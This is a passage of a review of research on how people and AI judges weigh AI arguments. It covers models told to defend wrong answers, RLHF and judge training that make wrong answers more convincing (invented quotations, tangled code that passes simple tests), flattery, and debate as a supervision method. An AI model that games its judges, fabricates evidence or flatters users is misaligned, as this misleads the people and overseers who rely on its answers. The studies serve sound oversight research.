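Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer, instead of having a conversation. With feedback, 25% of them followed a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Students given feedback therefore adjusted to a source's record even when it gave no arguments, so they had apparently learned how often the source was right rather than how to recognise its bad arguments.

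Knowing that an adviser is unreliable also does not always stop people from following it. In the first experiment, participants gave the adviser that had always been wrong a reliability rating of 2.5 out of 7, but most still accepted its last answer. They thought it about equally likely that the adviser was making mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them. The experimenters had told it to argue for the wrong answers, and it could have given the right ones.

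People learned more in Liu and colleagues' quiz. Their likelihood of following Claude when it argued for a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 points per question, with no clear decline when it argued for a right one. People who stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it then followed Claude's advice 61% of the time, down from 73%. The same experience with a human partner made no difference.

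The difference may be because the quiz was easier. People who know that an adviser is wrong about one thing can use that knowledge as feedback on the adviser. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were poor judges of what they knew, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Even people who resisted false claims in the early conversations did not become more sceptical of the adviser later. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

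### When the truth had an advantage

An adviser that has always been right is usually arguing for something true, so it is hard to separate the effect of its record from the effect of its current claim being true. To avoid this problem, Jones and colleagues combined the first conversations from all four experiments, when the adviser had no record yet, with the last conversations from the three experiments in which its claim was randomly true or false. In the resulting 677 conversations where a model disagreed with the participant, people accepted 81% of the true claims and 71% of the false ones.

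This is a slight truth advantage. If a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, learning that a participant accepted it raises the chance to only 53%.

The advantage depended heavily on how sure people were beforehand. In the statistical model that Jones and colleagues fitted to these conversations, it was about one percentage point for participants who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the change came from people who had started with the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, their predicted chance of being talked out of it fell from 82% to 60%. For people who had started with the wrong answer, that chance fell only from 83% to 77%.

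Confidence alone cannot explain this, because the people who were wrong were just as sure. Perhaps those who were confidently right more often knew a fact or reason that contradicted the false argument. If so, some knowledge of the subject protected them, and people without it were about as easy to lead away from the truth as towards it. This analysis was exploratory, but the pattern became slightly stronger when Jones and colleagues excluded conversations in which the model had stopped arguing for its assigned position.

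Right answers also seem to be more persuasive only in conversation. In the third experiment, among students who received no feedback, the model persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it in the first four conversations when its answer was right, and 48% when it was wrong. The one-line messages persuaded 25% when the answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. So people learned something about whether an answer was right from hearing the case for it and questioning it, rather than simply finding the right answers more plausible at first sight.

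One question shows how this can happen. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the question is on which day it is half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When the experimenters told a model to argue for day 5, it abandoned that position in 54% of conversations, and this question accounted for almost half of all the cases in which a model abandoned its assigned position. The correct answer is highly demonstrable in Laughlin and Ellis's sense, because anyone can see that doubling the day 9 size gives the day 10 size.

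For another question, people had to decide whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would have the smoother surface. Even when the model was defending the correct answer, it repeatedly gave the height of Mount Everest on the shrunken Earth as about 0.15 millimetres, when it should be about 0.04. Few people could spot this error during a short chat. Someone might reasonably believe such an explanation and reach the right answer for a bad reason.

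Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. Participants who enjoy thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. The model also persuaded participants more often when it flattered them in its first message. Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

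### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5, an OpenAI model, with human advisers recruited online. Both had to defend positions the experimenters assigned, and the person they advised learned the right answer after each conversation. For the last question, on which that person had been very confident, the experimenters randomly assigned the adviser a true or false claim.

| Adviser | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
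|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |

GPT-5 was better than humans at persuading people of true claims, and much better at persuading them of false ones. A person's acceptance of a claim was therefore stronger evidence that it was true when the adviser was human. If a claim had a 50% chance of being true, acceptance would raise that to about 66% if a human had argued for it, and to about 55% if GPT-5 had. The gap in acceptance between true and false claims was statistically clear for humans and borderline for GPT-5, but with only 263 final conversations, Jones and colleagues could not establish that the two gaps differed.

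The human advisers often did the job poorly. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's, and even when defending a true claim they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One told a participant that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Such mistakes may explain why a good record made people only slightly more likely to follow human advisers. After four correct conversations, people followed them 51% of the time, compared with 45% for those with a mixed record. For GPT-5, the figures were 90% and 55%.

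People often defend false claims clumsily, but GPT-5 defended them fluently and never gave up its position in 702 conversations. GPT-4.5, used in the earlier experiments, gave up its position in a small share of its conversations. If this difference is typical, listeners who wait for an adviser to falter will catch fewer false claims from newer models.

### Explanations attached to a verdict

Much AI advice comes as a verdict with a short explanation and no discussion. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 589 Americans 20 true and false news headlines. Participants rated on a five-point scale how true each headline seemed, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written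 by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model.

Wrong verdicts without explanations lowered belief in true headlines by about 1.7 points and raised belief in false ones by about 0.7. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.7 and 0.3 points, respectively. Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.4 points for true headlines and 0.3 for false ones.

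They had not registered that comparison in advance, and it may not mean that the deceptive explanations were better arguments. If people already lean towards the right view of a headline, a deceptive explanation has more room to change their views than an honest one, which mostly confirms them. The quiz had the same problem. There is stronger evidence that a wrong verdict is more convincing with a reason than without one.

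Some explanations worked better than others. One headline stated that the broadcaster Newsmax was planning an expansion to benefit from support for Donald Trump. GPT-3's reason for calling it true was that Newsmax had vocally supported Trump and had hired his former campaign manager, but both could be true of a company with no plans to expand. Danry and colleagues checked each explanation for gaps of this kind, and found that people were less likely to believe a false headline when the reason given did not support it. So readers noticed some flaws in the logic, even though they often could not check the facts.

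An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that people who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no less vulnerable to deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. The earlier version also includes trivia questions, and an error in one shows how hard such materials are to prepare. It labels the explanation that an aircraft's black box is black as honest and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This error does not affect the results for headlines.

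In these studies the experimenters deliberately made the AI defend wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) examines the more ordinary case of a model that makes mistakes without being told to. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, used short profiles to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount, and was right about 70% of the time. The 320 participants saw the same profiles and the model's predictions, and made their own decisions. Some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

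People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but they did not make better decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people who saw only a prediction were noticeably more likely to follow it when it was right, presumably because they compared it with the profile. Decisions did not improve with explanations because these made people follow wrong predictions more often too, by at least as much as right ones. This happened even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been correct. People followed predictions presented with extreme persuasion no more often than those with neutral explanations.

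### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that an AI can argue people out of false beliefs. According to Liu and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories, including ones about faked moon landings and vaccines. Many people had thought evidence would do little to change such believers' minds.

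Later studies suggest that this effect does not depend on people deferring to a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked even when participants thought the AI was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite, rather than because of, people seeing them as AI. The most likely cause is therefore the content of the conversations.

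However, an experiment in which the AI argues only for the truth can show that accurate arguments persuade, but not that they persuade better than false ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested models that argued either for or against conspiracy theories. On average, arguing against the theories had no inherent advantage in changing what people believed.

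Accurate arguments had some other advantages. They were more likely to produce very large changes of mind, and the effects of false arguments could be reversed. Accurate arguments also had more influence on what people were willing to post on social media. When models complied with their instructions, arguments against conspiracy theories moved people's posts about three times as far as arguments for them did. The ratio was 28 when the comparison included conversations in which a model refused to promote a conspiracy theory, so the models' refusals contributed more to this advantage than people's judgment did.

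### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different participants. In the analyses by Jones and colleagues, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, so accepting its answer meant changing one's mind. Liu and colleagues also counted people who would have chosen the adviser's answer anyway, and most people would have chosen the right answer without advice. Their result is different if we count only the answers that Claude changed. Claude corrected about 41% of wrong answers and changed about 22% of right answers to wrong ones, a difference of 19 points. Jones and colleagues estimated a similar difference, 17 points, for people who were 90% sure of their answer. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the two teams found similar effects.

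How much of this advantage remains depends on the type of question. Many people know some of the answers in a general quiz. The reasoning questions were so hard that participants scored about 49% on their own, no better than guessing. People who are guessing can rely only on the argument, and the truth advantage nearly disappeared on these questions. The exceptions are likely to be questions like the sourdough starter question, where a single remark exposes the wrong answer. Many political questions have no agreed answer to score people against, so researchers who study political persuasion have to check the accuracy of individual claims instead.

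It also matters whether the adviser would have chosen the answer it is defending. When experimenters make a capable model defend a wrong answer, it usually has to argue against the answer it would otherwise give, which could weaken its case. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models abandoned 8% of the false positions they had to defend, but only one of 1,467 true ones. If people seem to believe models more when they are right, this may be partly because the models are defending answers they would have given anyway.

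The human advisers had answered the same questions themselves before giving advice. They persuaded 26% of people when they defended a false answer they had rejected, but 43% when they defended a false answer they had chosen. In the second case, the gap between true and false claims was no longer statistically clear. A model that has made an honest mistake is in the same position as an adviser defending their own wrong answer, so experiments with deliberately deceptive advisers may overestimate how often people would catch the mistake.

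## Does making an AI more convincing make it less accurate?

In most experiments so far, researchers told a model which answer to defend. Developers rarely do this with the models people use every day, but they do train them to give answers people approve of. A model trained this way may become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become harder to spot.

### Which mistakes survive training

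To train a model on human approval, developers first ask people to rate or compare sample answers. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. The main model then writes many answers, and training makes those with high predicted ratings more common. Noticeable mistakes therefore become rarer, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that the mistakes that remain tend to be ones raters miss.

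Suppose a model answers 100 questions and a rater checks the answers:

| Type of answer | Number of answers | Share the rater approves | Approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Wrong, with an obvious mistake | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Wrong, with a subtle mistake | 20 | 70% | 14 |

If the model's later answers resemble the approved ones, 54 out of 70 will be right, and accuracy will rise from 60% to 77%. But the rater's false acceptance rate will also rise. The rater accepted 16 of the original 40 wrong answers, or 40%, and would accept about 63% of the wrong answers that remain, because nearly all of them contain subtle mistakes. Training has removed the mistakes that the rater could see, without making any single answer more persuasive.

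In this example, the model could earn approval by being right more often. But if the questions are too hard for it, or it lacks the information to answer them, it may be able to win more approval only by making wrong answers look better. Its accuracy then stays the same while the false acceptance rate rises. Researchers call it *judge hacking* when a model wins a judge's approval through the judge's systematic errors rather than by being correct.

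Raters can also reward qualities other than correctness, such as agreement with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters in an Anthropic dataset were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training models on predictions of these preferences sometimes made them agree with users at the expense of the truth. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

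### Persuading people about politics

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested which changes make a model more persuasive and how those changes affect its accuracy. The three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A model tried to persuade each participant of a position in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

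Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims that the models made. A language model looked up each claim on the web and scored its accuracy. On a sample of claims, the model's scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

| Change to the model | Persuasion, in points on the 100-point scale | Share of claims that were accurate |
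|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training, with the same later training | +1.8 | Higher in larger models |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | Down 12.5 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | +2.3 | Down 2.2 points |
| Imitating the most successful earlier conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | Up 4.9 points |
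| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | +2.3 | Down 16 points for the newer GPT-4o |

The first row shows that persuasiveness and accuracy can rise together, as they did in larger models when the researchers gave every model the same later training. Accuracy fell when the researchers selected replies for persuasiveness or asked models for more evidence. It also fell between the two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be about the same size. OpenAI has not disclosed how their later training differed, so outsiders cannot tell which change caused the drop.

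Tailoring the conversation to the individual added only about 0.4 points, even when the model knew the person's age, gender and politics. Some well-known techniques, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The most successful instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It led the newer GPT-4o to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

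They also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition they tested. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A participant would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and 16 accurate claims instead of five.

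The false claims do not seem to have made these models persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, they found no sign that false claims persuaded people more than the same number of accurate ones would have. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a side effect of making models more persuasive. A plausible reason is that a model required to produce 25 facts for one side soon runs out of facts it can state accurately.

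However, the test with made-up information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it could hardly have shown whether people resist a speaker who makes many more false claims.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The models in this study also persuaded mainly with relevant facts and evidence, some of which were wrong. In all three countries, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the political right. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), point out that this happened even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. Telling a model to be accurate evidently does not ensure that it will be, especially if it has more good evidence for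 one side than for the other.

### Is persuasion through facts good news?

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford takes an optimistic view of both studies. Stafford argues that models persuade the way people do, by giving evidence and making arguments, rather than with secret words that bypass people's judgment. This works better than many techniques psychologists have proposed. If evidence can change people's minds, better evidence can change them back. Stafford expects people to stop trusting models that sacrifice accuracy, which in the long run would give the advantage to whoever has the facts on their side.

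Other evidence supports the idea that the facts themselves matter. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, describes an experiment in which a model became much less persuasive when it was told not to make factual claims. But people can be persuaded by factual claims without being good at telling which ones are true. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and nothing indicates that participants gave less weight to the false ones. They had little chance to check more than 20 claims during a nine-minute conversation. Some may have weighed the evidence carefully, while others may have been impressed by the amount, as in Chaiken's early experiments on the number of arguments.

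Stafford acknowledges the problem in a side note, which compares generating whatever sounds persuasive, regardless of its truth, to bullshit as philosophers define it. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, but a long list of facts from such a model is weaker evidence for a conclusion than the same list from a speaker who had checked them.

The expectation that people will stop trusting inaccurate models depends on people discovering the mistakes. In the reasoning experiments described earlier, people who never learned the answers followed an always-wrong adviser about as often as an always-right one. People can also lose trust for other reasons. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers instructed ChatGPT to remain truthful while trying to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when the researchers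 had warned participants that it was biased against their party. The warning concerned the source rather than the accuracy of its claims, so it reduced persuasion even though the model was defending the consensus among economists.

Stafford's optimism is more reasonable in an election campaign, because opponents and journalists have a strong incentive to expose false claims. A reviewer who reads a long technical argument alone doesn't have that help.

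### Training on human approval

Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately selected replies for persuasiveness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports the first systematic test of whether ordinary training on human approval can unintentionally make wrong answers more convincing. In that study, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on two tasks and had people evaluate answers from before and after training.

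In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide. The passage was typically about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, so few could have read it all carefully. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

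The experimenters trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from ordinary users' votes on which of two chatbot answers was better. The other had learned to imitate people who judged arguments about the same kind of passage. For the programs, they used an automatic substitute for human approval. They had noticed that evaluators usually tried two or three simple tests, so they gave a reward when a program passed the two simplest tests available.

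| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, users' votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

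Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the reading model trained on users' votes. Together with the other changes in the first row, this means that practically all of the additional approvals went to wrong answers. In the second row, evaluators ended up with an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

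Bayes' rule can convert these rates into the chance that an accepted answer was right. About half of the answers in the reading task were right, and the figures in the first row imply that evaluators accepted roughly two thirds of the right answers both before and after training. Before training, an evaluator's acceptance would have raised the chance that an answer was right from 50% to about 59%. After training, the chance would have been about 49%, so acceptance was no longer evidence that the answer was right. Evaluators also accepted about two thirds of the correct programs, and acceptance would have raised a 50% chance that a program was correct to 69% before training and to 58% afterwards. These are estimates, because the experimenters measured false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

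Wen and colleagues checked whether lower effort or a few gullible evaluators could explain the result. Evaluators made no less effort with the trained models, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. In each of the three set-ups, at least 71% of evaluators made more errors after the models were trained.

Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and the contradiction alerted evaluators to a problem. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it was better at inventing evidence. In one case it made up a quotation full of economic statistics about open-access journals, and an evaluator accepted the answer because of the statistics.

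The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators found the logic harder to follow and had to rely on their tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. A program from before training passed 58% of the full set but looked worse, because its mistake was easier to find and it failed the evaluator's first test.

In a smaller comparison, Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for correct answers. Correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model chose better answers, but its explanations were not very convincing, so evaluators were often unsure. Developers can therefore make a model more accurate without making it more convincing, but only if they know the right answers.

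### A dispute about the training experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results. They found that during training on the reading task, the software cut off the passages so early that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model did not see the passage, so it could score arguments only on how good they sounded. When the researchers repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and adjusted its arguments to match.

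They then repaired the set-up for the version trained on users' votes by giving both models the full passage, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and letting the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, the new model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

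*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, was published with a reply from the original team. The team says many developers also cut long texts short because they lack the computing power to train on them. It says it deliberately kept the passage from the reward model to imitate people who do not have time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper did not mention this and presented the set-up as standard practice.

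The critique greatly weakens the claim that standard training will make models misleading. It does not undo the human results, since real evaluators, who had the passage, accepted many more of the model's wrong answers after training. The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests, which is that training on approval can make errors more convincing when neither the model nor the source of its reward can identify the right answer. These conditions are a poor match for how a developer would train a model to answer reading questions, but are closer to training a model to argue about claims that nobody knows how to check.

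The false acceptance rate for the repaired model is also unknown, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the experiment with human evaluators. The model still gets 28% of its answers wrong, and those mistakes may have become harder to spot, as in the example with 100 answers.

The programming result has held up somewhat better, although the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

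### AI judges in place of people

Human evaluations are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly let AI models judge answers during training. Researchers can then measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers over thousands of trials. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3, answer primary-school mathematics problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou trained the model with direct preference optimisation, a newer method than the one Wen and colleagues used. It takes pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected, and makes the model more likely to write answers like the accepted one.

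Zhou prevented the model from reasoning at length, so it got only about 21% of the problems right. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge's truth advantage, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, fell from 31 points to 6. An accepted answer had a 28% chance of being right before training and 21% afterwards.

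The mistakes also fooled judges that were not used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted. Sizes are given in parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The same model (Qwen3, 4 billion parameters) | 65% | 91% |
| Larger Qwen3 (14 billion) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 48% | 57% |
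| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion), Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

Adding judges gives little protection if they share the same weaknesses. Requiring three judges from different companies to agree helped less than one might hope, because they tended to accept the same wrong answers. When Zhou used the panel's agreement as the reward, the panel's false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73% as the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once.

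The danger was much smaller when the model was able to answer correctly. Zhou measures it as the judge's acceptance rate minus the model's true accuracy. This gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, because the worst a judge can do is accept every answer. When allowed to reason, the model solved 84% of a related set of problems, and the gap after training was about 9 points, compared with 74 in the main experiment. Judge hacking also does not always occur. In a version with Gemma as both writer and judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose significantly in only three of five runs.

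The same thing can happen without any training. Zhou had a model write 16 programs for each problem and had a judge pick the best one. The judge's confidence in its choices rose to near certainty, but only 29% of the chosen programs worked, compared with 27% of programs picked at random. Someone who asks an AI for many drafts of an argument and keeps the most convincing one is doing the same kind of selection.

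The mathematics judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1% when it had to write down its own answer before assessing the one shown. It could already solve most of these problems, but seeing a plausible solution had influenced it. Answering first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

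In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on similar problems against several judges, in 12 combinations. Wang used group relative policy optimisation, in which a model writes several answers to each question and learns from those that score above the group's average. No combination improved average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points, although acceptance rose wherever Wang recorded it. With the weakest judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. With the strongest judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy did not change.

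As a control, Wang rewarded the models for correct answers. The larger model's accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the judge was at least part of the reason that model had otherwise made no progress. The smaller model did not clearly improve even when rewarded for correct answers.

Wang examined whether the speed and extent of judge hacking depend on the judge's own ability or on the gap in ability between the judge and the model it supervises. If the judge's own ability matters most, training human reviewers better should help even as AI systems improve, but if the gap matters most, reviewers whose ability stays the same will become less reliable. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less in the long run. In two planned comparisons, hacking came sooner where the judge's lead over the model was larger, the opposite of what the gap explanation predicts.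 However, 12 combinations of judge and model were too few to settle the matter, and only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised.

Other experiments suggest that models can still exploit better judges. Wang cites work in which models learned to exploit more accurate mathematics checkers, especially those given extra training for the job. Yixin Liu and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before deciding were harder to exploit than those that did not, but models trained against them still succeeded partly by giving answers that tricked the judge.

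People might not make the same mistakes as these AI judges. In one of Wang's examples, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the model adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge accepted the answer, but a person who did the sum would reject it. Wang's judges had to answer yes or no without working anything out, and neither Wang nor Zhou tested the answers on people. The false acceptance rates of 90% or more therefore don't indicate how often a careful human reviewer would be fooled.

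Errors that get past a judge during selection should still fool people who share that judge's weaknesses. Wen and colleagues' programming model is direct evidence of this. Its training rewarded it only for passing two simple tests and used no human ratings, yet its wrong programs became better at fooling students who wrote their own tests. Like the automatic tests, the students' tests rarely covered the difficult cases.

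## Do people judge better after hearing two AIs argue opposite sides?

In most of the experiments so far, people heard only one side of a question. A student who hears only the argument that the sunken anchor raises the water level may not think of the right objection, but a second AI could supply it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debates between AIs to supervise systems that know more than the people judging them.

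The proposal depends on the hypothesis that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if an opponent can expose a false claim in terms the judge understands, making that claim loses the debate, so an AI trained to win should learn to avoid it. This works only if the best way to win is to inform the judge, rather than to confuse them or drag the debate out.

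If the hypothesis is right, people should judge more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, and the difference should grow as AI systems improve. A more skilled consultant is better at misleading the judge, but in a debate the opponent also gets better at noticing misleading arguments.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In two 2022 papers on the first tests with people, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported that one or two turns of debate did not help participants answer hard questions about long passages. People, not AI systems, wrote the arguments. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the debates also took place without full access to the information.

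Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 by using an *information asymmetry*, where the debaters could read a source that the judge could not. The source was a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words, and most people got the questions wrong after 45 seconds with the story. The judge saw the question, two possible answers, the arguments, and short quotes that the software marked as genuine. Because the stories were fiction, outside knowledge hardly helped, and nearly all judges began by giving each answer close to a 50% chance.

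The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the experimenters added consultancy several months after the debates began and the participants changed over time.

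Consultants who defended the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. Judges were right in 74% of consultancies, so consultants who defended the right answer must have convinced them about 88% of the time. If a consultant's answer had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, then by Bayes' rule it would have about a 69% chance once the judge accepted it. An answer that won a debate had an 84% chance of being right.

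In about half of the consultancies that misled the judge, the consultant had reason to hide a decisive passage and the judge failed to get them to reveal it. In a debate, the opponent can quote the passage. When judges got debates wrong, the debater arguing for the right answer had often failed to use important evidence. In a quarter of these cases, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a false claim.

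When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate had no detectable benefit. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the humans did, and it often repeated itself. It was also bad at deceiving judges. In consultancies, they were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, so an opponent would have had little deception to expose.

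*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of questions with a better AI debater. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. The debate result is close to the 89% or more that the researchers expected from people who could read the story.

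Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. Their confidence was a useful sign of whether they were right. When they were at least 75% confident after a debate, which happened on 65% of questions, they were right 94% of the time.

This procedure is simpler than the one Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed. In the original version, as Khan and colleagues point out, the judge has to decide only one small part of the dispute to settle all of it. The judges in these experiments read and weighed the whole debate.

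### What happens when debaters become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters help the judge reach the right answer. They made 20 debaters out of four language models by varying how many drafts each model wrote and how it revised them. The debaters competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and each received a chess-style rating. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. When two copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was more accurate if the model was more persuasive.

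In consultancy, by contrast, choosing the most persuasive of many drafts helped consultants defend wrong answers more than right ones, so the judge became less accurate. The same thing happened in Zhou's experiments, where nobody argued the other side and selecting answers for a judge's approval mainly produced more convincing mistakes. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training leaves models better at defending right answers than wrong ones, so they have more room to improve at deception. In a debate, selection also improves the opponent's rebuttals.

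These trends come from AI judges. The human judges saw only the most persuasive debaters, so the study did not test whether people also become more accurate as debaters improve. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern. When skilled humans argued instead of GPT-4, judges were more accurate in debates (84% versus 78%) but less accurate in consultancies (74% versus 80%). However, neither difference was statistically clear, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than persuasiveness.

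Verified quotes were probably essential. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have had no way to tell.

### Claims that people already have views about

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims that people were likely to have opinions about, rather than obscure science-fiction stories. Its 121 claims concerned COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Of the 68 American participants, half held mainstream scientific views and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

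GPT-4o argued for three rounds, either as two debaters or as one consultant, and the judge could ask questions between rounds. The models could cite a collection of accurate and misleading web sources, but the judge had to rely on what the models told them about these sources.

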